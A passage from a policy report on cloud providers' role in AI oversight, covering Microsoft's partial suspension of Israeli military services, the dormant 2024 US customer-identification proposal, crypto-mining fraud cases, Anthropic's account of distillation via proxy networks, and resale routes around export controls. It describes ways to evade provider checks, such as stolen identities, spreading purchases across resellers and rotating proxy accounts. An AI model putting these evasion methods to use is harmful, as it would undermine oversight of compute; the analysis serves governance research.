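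This matters for AI oversight because a provider's records may be much better for testing a specific allegation than for raising one. A regulator who suspected a particular company of training a very large model in a particular data centre could get a useful answer from the bills within days, but would probably learn little by asking whether any customer was doing something wrong. Researchers are testing telemetry classifiers that try to fill this gap by looking for suspicious work before anybody complains.

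### Switching off part of an account

Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services, but kept the ministry's account open and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The ministry continued to buy software, Azure services and language translation. Microsoft needed neither a court order nor access to Israeli territory to disable the subscriptions. It could not have disabled servers that the unit owned, and one source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have cost the unit much less than moving its data to Microsoft's.

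A provider may be able to disable a service in moments, but Microsoft took 50 days from the Guardian's report to do so. By then, a developer would be more than halfway through a 90-day training run. A check against a compute threshold should be faster than a legal inquiry into surveillance, because the provider would mostly be comparing numbers, but a fair process takes time in either case. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. That seems right when the provider has not looked at the files and could be wrong about them.

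Cutting off only part of a customer's service also leaves the rest available for the same work. The Israeli military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell AP how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of them. Suspending individual subscriptions has the same weakness as counting compute by account. Microsoft could have avoided this problem by monitoring all of the ministry's subscriptions together for a sudden rise in storage, but it has not said whether it did.

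### Moving to another provider

The unit seems to have moved its data before Microsoft acted. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites the Guardian's account that up to 8,000 terabytes left the Dutch data centre soon after the August report, perhaps for Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions about this. Copying that much data takes a little more than a week over a link of 100 gigabits a second, which large cloud customers can rent.

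Israeli officials played down the loss. One told AP that the decision did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army, and others told Israeli newspapers that the unit had expected the move and backed up its data, as Berger (2025) recounts in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*. Officials have a reason to minimize the effect of a sanction, but their account fits the reports that the data was already gone.

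A developer in the middle of a large training run would find it harder to switch providers. It could copy its saved progress quickly, but would then need tens of thousands of linked chips that nobody else had booked. Suspension should therefore disrupt a training run more than it disrupted an archive of phone calls, at least while chips are scarce. The disruption would be smaller if the developer had warning or, like OpenAI and Anthropic, already had a contract with a second supplier.

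Other providers may also have less freedom to act than Microsoft. Amazon and Google won Nimbus, Israel's government cloud tender, in 2021, and Microsoft did not. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that people in the industry believe the two winners accepted terms that make it difficult for them to cancel on their own initiative. If so, a customer can negotiate away its provider's power to suspend service. The largest AI developers also negotiate their own contracts, so a government that wanted cloud providers to enforce its rules would have to give them the power to suspend service in a law that contracts could not override.

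### Who should decide

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Biesecker and colleagues in May that a company was now dictating terms of use to a government at war, and compared it to a tank manufacturer limiting what a country may do with its tanks. Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, partly welcomes this power. He argues that courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies, so a company that can withdraw its service may be one of the few outside checks on them. But he doubts that companies can judge well which programmes are abusive, and he warns that security agencies may stop relying on private providers, especially foreign ones, if sudden cut-offs become common. He suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say.

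A rule based on compute would remove some of this discretion, because identifying "mass surveillance of civilians" takes judgement, while a legislature has chosen the figure of 10^26 FLOP. The provider would still have to decide whether its estimate of a customer's total compute was good enough to act on.

### What the local office knew

The Microsoft staff who knew most about the project may also have had the most to gain from it. Internal documents from 2023 valued the partnership at hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had clearer hints about the project's purpose than headquarters did. The source said these executives heard that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio, and "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

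In spring 2026 a team from Microsoft's headquarters went to Israel to examine how the subsidiary sold to the Ministry of Defense. Globes reported in May that the subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, was leaving after claims that its managers had not been fully open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Several managers in its governance department had also left, and Microsoft had put the subsidiary under its French branch. Microsoft said only that Haimovich was "stepping down" and listed his achievements, according to The National (2026).

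If Globes is right, know-your-customer checks face a conflict of interest that better forms will not remove. A provider's sales staff learn what a customer wants the machines for by talking to it, but they also depend on the sale. Egan and Heim expected that a developer who needed thousands of chips would have to talk to those same staff.

Secrecy makes this worse, because an employee with a clearance from a foreign government may know what a secret project is for and be forbidden to tell headquarters. In its final summary of the case, which The National (2026) reported on 5 June, Microsoft left the September findings unchanged and promised changes in five areas, including a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances outside the United States. Microsoft is also strengthening its checks before it signs national security contracts, and has opened a channel for employees to report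 misuse anonymously.

Employees had long been raising the subject. No Azure for Apartheid, a group that Microsoft workers founded in 2024, interrupted the company's fiftieth anniversary event in April 2025, and demonstrators entered Smith's office that August. By late September, Microsoft's response to the protests had led to more than a dozen employees being fired or arrested. Hossam Nasr, an organiser whom Microsoft had fired, called the September decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but said that it affected only "a small subset of services to only one unit".

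In *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a research organisation, praises Microsoft's steps but attributes them to outside journalism and the legal review that followed, not to internal criticism or whistleblowing. IHRB is right that internal protests did not prompt the action, but the journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company. Without those insiders, there might have been no precise allegation to check.

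### The case in late 2026

By May 2026, Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, according to estimates that Globes reported. Microsoft was left mainly with simpler products such as desktop software. Its contract with the ministry was due for renewal at the end of the year, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale. In August Microsoft appointed Nati Amsterdam, who had run Nvidia's Israeli business for a decade, to head its Israeli subsidiary, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026).

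On 7 May the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in a letter calling on Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses, EFF reported. On 7 December a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning about its remaining Israeli contracts, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

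That same day, two campaign groups, Ekō and The Rights Forum, complained to the Dutch data protection authority about a different service, Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, get medical care or visit family. According to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*, their complaint relies on internal records from a Microsoft whistleblower, which Amnesty International's Security Lab reviewed. The groups say technical logs show Microsoft's servers in Middenmeer, the Netherlands, handling the app's monitoring, security and login functions.

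The Dutch authority has grounds to act because of where the servers are located. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that European human rights laws might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. The regulator can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for certain violations of EU privacy law, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). It can also order Microsoft to hand over information, which neither the journalists nor the protesters could do.

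## The 2024 US proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

Microsoft knew that its customer was Israel's Ministry of Defense, but American officials have worried for years about foreign customers whom cloud companies cannot identify. Hackers abroad rent a server in the United States, attack American targets from it, and switch to another before investigators can trace them. If they rent through a foreign reseller, the reseller may not know who they are either.

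### Two executive orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and to propose a way to restrict accounts linked to hacking. The order put no duties on cloud companies directly, because executive orders instruct federal agencies. The national security adviser, O'Brien (2021), said it closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

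Commerce asked for ideas that September and received 21 comments, but it had still not proposed a rule when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, on 30 October 2023. Biden told Commerce to make providers responsible for identity checks by their foreign resellers. He also wanted providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that might be useful for hacking, out of concern that hackers would rent machines to build one.

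Commerce thus had to write one rule covering both hackers, who need a cheap server for a few days, and developers training large models, who need tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

### What providers would have to check

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on 29 January 2024. It would apply to every American company that rents out infrastructure as a service (IaaS), including resellers, and would cover free trials. Commerce refused to exempt small companies, arguing that hackers could use any of them to attack a whole network. Egan and Heim, by contrast, had wanted to check only the few customers near a compute threshold.

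Each provider would have to write and follow a "customer identification program". The provider would first work out which customers were foreign, because accounts held entirely by Americans would be exempt. A company would count as American only if all its beneficial owners were American. Since a provider cannot know this without asking, American customers would have to answer questions as well.

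For foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, the provider would have to collect:

- names, including any other names a business uses
- a street address, and the places where the customer will use the service
- for a company, the country where it is registered and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and a telephone number
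- the internet addresses from which the customer uses or manages the account, with the date and time of each access

Commerce left out national identity numbers after commenters persuaded it that verifying them would be too much work.

Providers already hold most of these details, but a customer can invent many of them. The larger change would be to make providers verify the details before opening an account. A provider could use documents, other methods or both, as long as it formed "a reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It would also have to decide in advance when to refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify, and how to help honest customers who failed the check. It would have to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

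Each year the provider would certify to Commerce that its program met the standard and describe how it worked, but it would not routinely report customers' names. It would also list its foreign resellers, say how many foreign customers it had failed to verify, and give a date for closing each of those accounts. The provider would have to name the tools it uses to detect reportable training runs, but Commerce did not say what tools would be good enough. Commerce could demand a copy of any program within ten days and request an audit.

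### Exemptions, bans and penalties

A provider could seek an exemption from the identity checks by running a program to deter abuse. It would have to watch for and respond to "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. The Secretary of Commerce would decide on each exemption after consulting the heads of defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence, and could revoke it at any time. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider pooled its analysis with other companies and volunteered evidence to investigators, which would give providers seeking an exemption a reason to do both.

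The exemption makes sense for hacking, because an account's behaviour may reveal more than a name, which could be stolen. Exempt providers would still have to report AI training.

The Secretary could also ban or restrict accounts held by a particular foreign person, or by people in a whole country, for up to a year at a time. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply with a ban. A hacker can change servers in days, so a ban would work better against an established reseller.

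Breaking the rule could bring a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring a fine of $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

### Reports on AI training

A provider would have 15 days to report a deal with a foreign customer that "results or could result" in the training of a reportable model. The report would identify the customer and estimate the number of operations in the training run. It would also give the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, the customer's measures against theft of the finished model, and any relevant security breaches in the past four years.

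The duty would depend on what the provider knew. Commerce took its definition of knowledge from the export rules, under which knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. A provider that deliberately avoided finding out would count as knowing. A company that leased 30,000 linked chips to a foreign AI laboratory would therefore have difficulty claiming it didn't know, even if it never saw the customer's code.

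Commerce gave examples of deals that providers would have to report. In one, an American company invests in a foreign one, pays partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train such a model. In another, an American company agrees to train an ordinary model for a foreign customer, and the deal would become reportable when the American company learns midway that the model will be more capable than planned.

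A report would not stop the training. The customer would not need permission, and Commerce would have to use another power to intervene.

### A start-up that rents through a reseller

Suppose a start-up in Lisbon wants to rent American servers through a reseller in Madrid. Two founders own 45 percent each, and an early employee owns the other 10 percent. The founders are beneficial owners because each holds more than 25 percent. The employee is one only if she has substantial control of the company. Commerce did not define "substantial control" and asked the public what it should mean.

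| Stage | The reseller in Madrid | The American provider |
|---|---|---|
| Before it can sell the service | Writes an identification program that meets the US standard | Makes sure the program meets the standard and notifies Commerce |
| The start-up applies | Collects and verifies the details of the company and both founders, and keeps the records | Has no direct duty, and may never learn the start-up's name |
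| Every year | Updates its program and reports on it to the provider | Certifies the reseller's program to Commerce |
| The start-up signs up for a reportable training run on 1 March | Reports it to the provider by 16 March | Passes the report to Commerce by 31 March |
| The provider finds that the reseller never checked anyone | Has to fix the problem | Takes steps to close the account, and must end the relationship within 30 days if it knows that the problem remains |

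If training began on the day the start-up signed, a 90-day run would be a third complete when the report reached Commerce.

The reseller would know who the start-up was, and the provider would have the most reliable record of what the rented machines did. Normally nobody would combine this information unless someone filed an AI training report. The start-up could also rent through three resellers. Each would check the founders correctly but not know about the other two, and the provider would see no connection between them. The proposal would therefore help the police identify who was behind a suspicious server, but it would do little to reveal structuring.

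### Cost

Many of the companies that commented in 2021 expected the checks to be expensive. In response, Commerce proposed letting each provider design a program to suit its size and risks, and letting resellers adopt their supplier's program. It estimated the total cost to American companies at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide partly because Commerce did not know how many companies sell cloud services. It counted 25 providers for its low estimate and added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers for its high one, although it thought most of them did not sell cloud services. Commerce left out the costs to foreign resellers and could not put a value on the benefits.

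Commerce may also have underestimated the work. It assumed that checking a customer would take an employee 20 minutes on average, and that the whole industry would need about 245,000 hours to set up the programs and start using them. That is enough time to check at most about 740,000 customers, while some individual companies have millions. Providers could automate much of the work, but small resellers would find that harder.

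The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, called identity checks "costly, burdensome (especially to small businesses)" and ineffective against large-scale abuse. It wanted the government to revise or rescind Executive Order 13984 and encourage good security practices instead. Some commenters had similarly argued in 2021 that skilled hackers would get around the checks. The best hackers probably would, but even a customer with a false identity leaves a payment record and a list of internet addresses, which investigators can use if the provider has kept them.

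The cost of identifying customers is a weaker objection when applied to AI training. Even the high estimate is less than half the $350 million that Heim and Egan calculated for one training run of 10^26 FLOP, and only a few customers can afford such a run. Most of the cost would come from checking foreigners who rent small servers.

### Privacy

The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, said the proposal had "fatal flaws" and warned of harm to internet users around the world who value the privacy of their data. In 2021 other commenters had asked Commerce to respect European and Californian privacy law. Commerce answered that the information was either not protected or fell under an exemption. It is hard to accept that the information is not protected, because European law protects names and home addresses. Commerce may be right that an exemption applies,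 but a European reseller would need to know which one before it checked anyone's identity.

Commerce limited the data it asked for, and providers would have to give access only to employees who needed it. Even so, the proposal would put the personal details of a very large number of foreigners on file because a few of them might be hackers. Egan and Heim's scheme would collect more about each owner, but from far fewer people.

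### Customers who go elsewhere

Some commenters in 2021 feared that the threat of bans would drive foreign customers to companies based outside the United States. Commerce did not dispute this, but promised that the Secretary would consider the harm to American providers' competitiveness before imposing a ban.

The objection is strong for ordinary servers, which a customer can rent almost anywhere. It was much weaker for AI chips when Commerce made its proposal, because few cloud regions outside the United States offered the H100. It has grown stronger as the chips have spread. A foreign cloud company that ran its own data centre would have no duties under the proposal. Commerce also said that a foreign subsidiary of an American provider would not count as an American provider.

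### Which models would count

The proposed reporting requirement covered any model that could help with malicious cyber activity and had the technical features of a "dual-use foundation model" or other "technical parameters of concern". Commerce's list of malicious cyber activities included social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets) and disinformation, and almost any good chatbot could help with both. The proposed text gave no FLOP figure, but Commerce said it would publish the technical conditions later, perhaps including a compute threshold, and update them as the technology changed.

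Keeping the threshold out of the main rule is reasonable, since thresholds go out of date so quickly. But companies would find it difficult to estimate the cost of reporting, or to comment usefully on it, without knowing which models counted. Cloud providers are also badly placed to judge what a customer's model will be able to do, since they normally see neither the code nor the data. The European Union's AI Act avoids this difficulty by putting its duties for large models on the developers, who know what they are training.

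### After January 2025

The Commerce Department accepted comments until 29 April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office. Agencies normally answer comments when they publish a final rule, so the Chamber of Commerce and the i2Coalition never got a formal reply to theirs.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had called for the AI training reports. Trump's own 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, remained in force. A notice in the Federal Register (March 2026) extended the national emergency over foreign hacking and listed the 2021 order among the measures taken under it. Commerce could therefore still require identity checks. It could probably extend them to customers of resellers, because the order also covers people who sublet cloud services.

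The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not seem to have tried to finalize the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. It is also missing from the highlights of the agency's spring 2025 plans in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). Those highlights include a proposed rule on "Cloud Computing Products and Services", but it is probably a different measure because it belongs to a series on supply chains that also covers drones and connected vehicles. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of Commerce's 2026 trade rule plans, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not list the 2024 proposal as pending, completed or withdrawn.

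In late 2026 the proposal appeared dormant, neither adopted nor formally dropped. Commerce used export law instead when it regulated access to rented chips in November 2026.

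## False and stolen accounts: crypto-mining fraud and proxy networks

With no US rule in force, cloud companies decide for themselves how carefully to check who a customer is. In two criminal cases, Ho Jun Jia of Singapore and Charles Parks of Nebraska each lied about who they were to get millions of dollars of computing from large American providers, and left most of it unpaid. Both used it to mine cryptocurrency, which means competing to verify transactions in a digital currency for a reward in that currency. Mining appeals to thieves because it turns large amounts of computing almost directly into money.

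### Ho Jun Jia and a borrowed reputation

Ho first opened an AWS account in 2016, under his own name. AWS barred him after a few months because he could not pay, according to The New Paper's *Singaporean impersonated US game developer chairman to buy $7m of cloud services*, which reported on his court hearing in March 2022. In 2017 he forged American driving licences for a dark web forum, and its owner rewarded him with the personal details of about 70 people, including Marc Merrill, co-founder of the video game company Riot Games.

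Ho used Merrill's social security number and other details to get into his American Express account, then redirected the account's emails to his own address. On 3 November 2017 he opened an AWS account as Merrill. According to Threatpost, US prosecutors alleged that the game developer was already a large AWS customer and that Ho took advantage of that. He also registered a web domain imitating a company that the developer's organisation had recently bought, and invented a contact named Daniel Piers to correspond with AWS.

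AWS noticed something odd and suspended the account for verification more than once. Each time, Ho sent documents from Merrill's American Express account. He also forged a driving licence with a photograph of Merrill he had found online. When charges to the card failed in December, he persuaded AWS to keep the service running.

| Period | Computing Ho used at AWS | What AWS knew or did |
|---|---|---|
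| November 2017 | About $0.1 million | Opened the account for "Merrill" |
| December 2017 | $1.87 million | Could not charge the card, but continued the service |
| 1 to 27 January 2018 | $3.21 million | Emailed repeatedly about unpaid bills, then suspended the account |

In January Ho used roughly as much computing each day as he had in all of November. The account lasted 85 days, nearly as long as the 90-day training run in the earlier examples. Ho was briefly one of AWS's largest users by volume of data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*. The game developer's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone discovered the fraud.

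Ho also obtained about $250,000 of computing from Google in Merrill's name, according to The Star (2022). When he tried AWS again in the name of another man, Harold Borland, he got $21 worth. Borland may have had no standing with AWS that Ho could exploit, though AWS may also have become more careful.

Singapore's police began investigating in March 2019. They searched financial records, worked with AWS and Google, and traced a user ID to Ho's social media accounts, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files* (2024). They arrested him that September, and American prosecutors unsealed a 14-count indictment in October. In Singapore, Ho pleaded guilty to 12 charges, including drug consumption as well as the frauds, and received a ten-year sentence in June 2022. Merrill got his money back, but Ho had repaid nothing.

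### Charles Parks and the school with no students

Parks made up customers rather than impersonating a famous one, opening numerous accounts with two providers from January to August 2021 under various names, email addresses and company affiliations. Some of the email addresses belonged to companies he ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. He obtained more than $3.5 million of computing and used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*.

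Prosecutors did not name the providers but said they were based in Seattle and Redmond. The providers were almost certainly AWS and Microsoft Azure, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Alleged Cryptojacking Scheme Consumed $3.5 Million of Stolen Computing*.

Like Ho, Parks talked the providers into giving him more computing power and more time to pay. When they asked about "questionable data usage" and his growing debts, he deflected, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). For example, according to the department's announcement of his sentence, he told one provider that he was using the machines to build an online training company that would "serve 10,000 students simultaneously", but there was no such company.

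Parks also structured his money transfers so that banks would not have to report them. Police arrested him in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. He also had to give up $500,000 and a Mercedes.

A check on beneficial owners might have shown that Parks controlled both companies, which would have linked some of his accounts to him. It would have been less effective against Ho, because Merrill was a real person with a real company. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal might have missed both men because it exempted accounts held entirely by Americans. Parks was American, and Ho had a forged American driving licence.

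### Why billing after use creates the opening

A provider that charges by the hour cannot calculate the bill until the customer has used the machines. It normally charges the card for a month of use at a time, so the customer is in effect using the machines on credit. A thief who increases his use quickly can run up a very large debt before the first large charge fails. By January, Ho's debt was growing by about $119,000 a day while AWS waited for a reply to its emails.

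AWS could have cut its losses to about $2 million by stopping Ho's service at the end of December. But charges also fail for innocent reasons, such as an expired card, and a provider that shut off every customer at the first failed charge would take shops and hospitals offline. It therefore makes sense to give an established company time to sort out a payment, and Ho exploited this by posing as one.

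Providers can protect their income by charging in advance, as AWS does for Capacity Blocks, its reservations of AI chips. But advance payment doesn't establish who the customer is. Someone who signs up under a false name and pays on time causes the provider no loss, so the provider has little commercial reason to check who they are.

The same priority shaped AWS's dealings with Ho. AWS's verification requests tested whether he could produce documents matching the cardholder, and he could. When the payments stopped, AWS wrote to an email address that Ho had set up himself. Calling the people at the game company who already managed its AWS account would have tested his identity much better, though it would have been slower and more awkward for a genuine customer. The 2016 ban did not stop him because it applied to an account in his own name, and he came back under someone else's.

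Sometimes the person using an account is not the customer it is registered to. Joshua Armbrust resigned from Digital River, an online commerce company in Minnesota, in February 2020. Between December 2020 and May 2021, he mined cryptocurrency by logging in to the company's AWS account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Checking Digital River's registration and owners would have turned up nothing wrong. Allan Scherr likewise used other people's accounts at MIT with stolen passwords.

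A large mining operation on ordinary cloud servers is suspicious in itself, because anyone paying full price would lose most of the money. Parks produced less than 30 cents of cryptocurrency for each dollar of computing, and the cryptocurrency Ho mined was worth at most about 30 percent of his AWS bill at the time. Large-scale AI training doesn't raise the same suspicion, because companies routinely pay full price for it.

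### 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges

The customers in the third scheme wanted an AI model's answers and could apparently pay for them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting answers from its Claude models to train their own. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

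Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic complains that the three companies distilled a competitor's model, against its terms of service. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

According to Anthropic, the developers got around this through commercial proxy services, which open accounts and sell access to them without the AI company's permission. The AI company sees the proxy's accounts but not the customers behind them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The accounts were spread over Anthropic's service and other companies' cloud platforms, and when Anthropic banned one, another replaced it.

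The total averages about 670 exchanges per account, which is not unusual for a business customer. Anthropic therefore had to link the accounts to detect the scheme, and it used different evidence for each company.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was collecting, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic made the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grades for other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised timing, identical patterns, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
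| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, image recognition | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Request metadata is the information sent with a request, other than the question itself. Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same users on their platforms.

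Anthropic also detected the scheme from the prompts. For example, a single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning is harmless, but Anthropic saw similar prompts arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. It caught MiniMax while the collection was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

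Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check which company was behind which account. It also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with all three companies and supports export controls, which it argued the campaigns justified. Still, metadata leading to named researchers is fairly specific evidence that a proxy's other customers would be unlikely to produce by accident.

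### How the companies and China's government responded

None of the three had responded publicly or to reporters' questions when TechInformed published its article on the accusations. A public reply came after a second accusation. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Moonshot had just released its Kimi K3 model.

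Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, joked in reply that building a leading model in 15 days must be a Guinness world record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia dated Fable's release to 1 July and K3's to 15 July, but Anthropic had announced Fable 5 on 9 June, which makes the gap about five weeks. Five weeks is still short for developing a whole model, but a developer could add another model's answers late in training. Xia's timing argument also doesn't apply to the February accusation, which concerned earlier Claude models.

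*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that several AI researchers said the US government had not backed up its July claim with evidence, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. China's Ministry of Commerce also said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence", according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The practice may be common, but that does not answer the charge about false accounts, which the ministry did not mention.

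### What exposed each scheme

| Scheme | Identity checks | Payment data | Usage patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, posing as Merrill | AWS asked for documents and accepted stolen and forged ones | Failed charges and unpaid bills led AWS to suspend the account | Very heavy use did not stop the service |
| Parks | The providers accepted an invented business | Unpaid balances prompted questions, which he deflected | Odd usage prompted questions, which he deflected |
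| Proxy accounts, according to Anthropic | Did not keep the accounts out | Shared payment methods helped to link DeepSeek's accounts | Repeated prompts and coordinated timing exposed the campaigns |

Identity checks exposed none of the three. Payment data stopped Ho because he ran out of ways to pay, and it would have shown nothing unusual if the card had kept working. Anthropic, which did not accuse the Chinese developers of leaving bills unpaid, used payment data to find accounts that shared a payment method. This can work even when every bill is paid and every name is false.

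All three schemes also exploited the special treatment that providers give promising customers. Ho and Parks obtained deferred billing, and both used convincing stories to get higher limits. An identity check before a provider raises a customer's limits therefore needs evidence from someone other than the customer. Anthropic found that the fraudulent accounts most often came in through its arrangements for education, security research and start-ups, and it has since tightened verification there.

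A cloud company that rents out whole machines has less information about its customers' activity than Anthropic, which receives its users' questions. But it has their card details, internet addresses and login times, which the 2024 proposal would have required it to record for foreign customers. It could compare these details across accounts without looking at customers' work.

A large training run is also harder to hide than a distillation campaign. Its chips have to exchange data constantly over fast links, so a developer could not spread it over 20,000 small accounts as the proxy network spread its questions. Fraud on the scale of the mining cases would also be too small to pay for such a run. At $5 per chip-hour, the $3.5 million that Parks obtained would buy about 700,000 chip-hours, enough for roughly 10^24 FLOP. That is a hundredth of California's threshold, but enough to fine-tune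 a model trained at the threshold.

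## Chinese institutions buying US cloud services through resellers

A customer who buys cloud services through someone else can stay out of the provider's records without forging anything. Chinese universities and state laboratories have bought American cloud services this way, through local intermediaries. Much of what outsiders know about these purchases comes from tenders that the buyers published themselves.

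### Who signs, who owns the account and who gets the bill

Cloud companies sell partly through resellers, sometimes in several layers. Microsoft, for example, may sell to a distributor, which sells to a smaller reseller, which sells to the end customer. The smaller reseller has no billing relationship with Microsoft.

What AWS learns about the end customer depends mainly on who owns the account. Under AWS's end customer account model, the customer has an account in its own name and accepts AWS's terms, and the reseller takes over the bill. Under the solution provider account model, the reseller owns the account and lets the customer use it on the reseller's own terms. The table shows the same choice for sales through a distributor, based on AWS's *Program Guide for End Customers* (2024) and its older reseller terms (2021).

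| | The customer owns the account | The distributor owns the account |
|---|---|---|
| Name on the account | The customer's full legal name | The distributor's |
| Terms of use | The customer's agreement with AWS | The customer's agreement with the reseller |
| Master login | The customer holds it | The distributor normally keeps it and issues limited logins |
| AWS's bill | Goes to the distributor | Goes to the distributor |
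| Machines and hours | AWS and the distributor see them | AWS and the distributor see them |
| Who the user is | AWS has a name and email domain on the account | AWS relies on what the distributor reports |

Under the 2021 terms, which AWS may have changed since, the distributor sent AWS a monthly report with each end customer's company name, email domain, city and country. The report arrived after the customer had started using the machines, and the distributor got the information from the reseller. When registering a resale, a partner must now give little more than the account number, the sector and a display name of up to 30 characters, according to AWS's *CreateRelationship* documentation. Stating who owns the account is optional.

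Resale also distorts counts of compute by payer. When the distributor pays, its unrelated customers are combined into one total, while a customer who buys through two distributors is split between two totals. Since November 2025, AWS partners have been able to resell by taking over a customer's invoices (AWS, 2025). AWS's *Best practices* recommends that these partners put only one customer in each group of accounts. If they do, AWS can count each customer separately, whoever pays.

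Google and Microsoft also separate a reseller's customers. A Google reseller creates a billing subaccount for each customer and sees its customers listed by name and domain. Microsoft requires the end customer to accept its agreement before an order goes through. The partner may confirm this acceptance on the customer's behalf, and Microsoft then emails the person who signed. Audits found that some partners struggled to prove customers' acceptance, so Microsoft (2025) announced a stricter confirmation process for new customers from that October. But the partner still supplies the signatory's email address, so it could invent a signatory. Ho Jun Jia deceived AWS in a similar way, and AWS kept communicating with a contact he had invented.

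None of these rules helps when an intermediary opens an ordinary account and gives the login to someone else. It is unclear whether the intermediaries in the Chinese cases were authorised resellers.

### Renting chips they could not buy

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The following March, the Financial Times reported that Chinese AI companies were renting the chips instead. According to *Chinese AI companies avoid US sanctions by using cloud services*, Techzine's summary of the report, the voice recognition company iFlytek was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips to develop new products. The US government had already blacklisted iFlytek over allegations that it helped Beijing suppress the Uyghurs. According to *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, long-term rentals let companies like iFlytek train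 AI systems effectively.

Some of this business probably did not involve an American provider. AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai cloud company founded by former employees of Nvidia and Alibaba's cloud unit, charged $10 an hour for eight of its own A100s, or $1.25 per chip. An executive at a Shenzhen provider told the Financial Times that many customers approached it through shell companies. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, noted that one press report gave no evidence that the provider it described was outside China.

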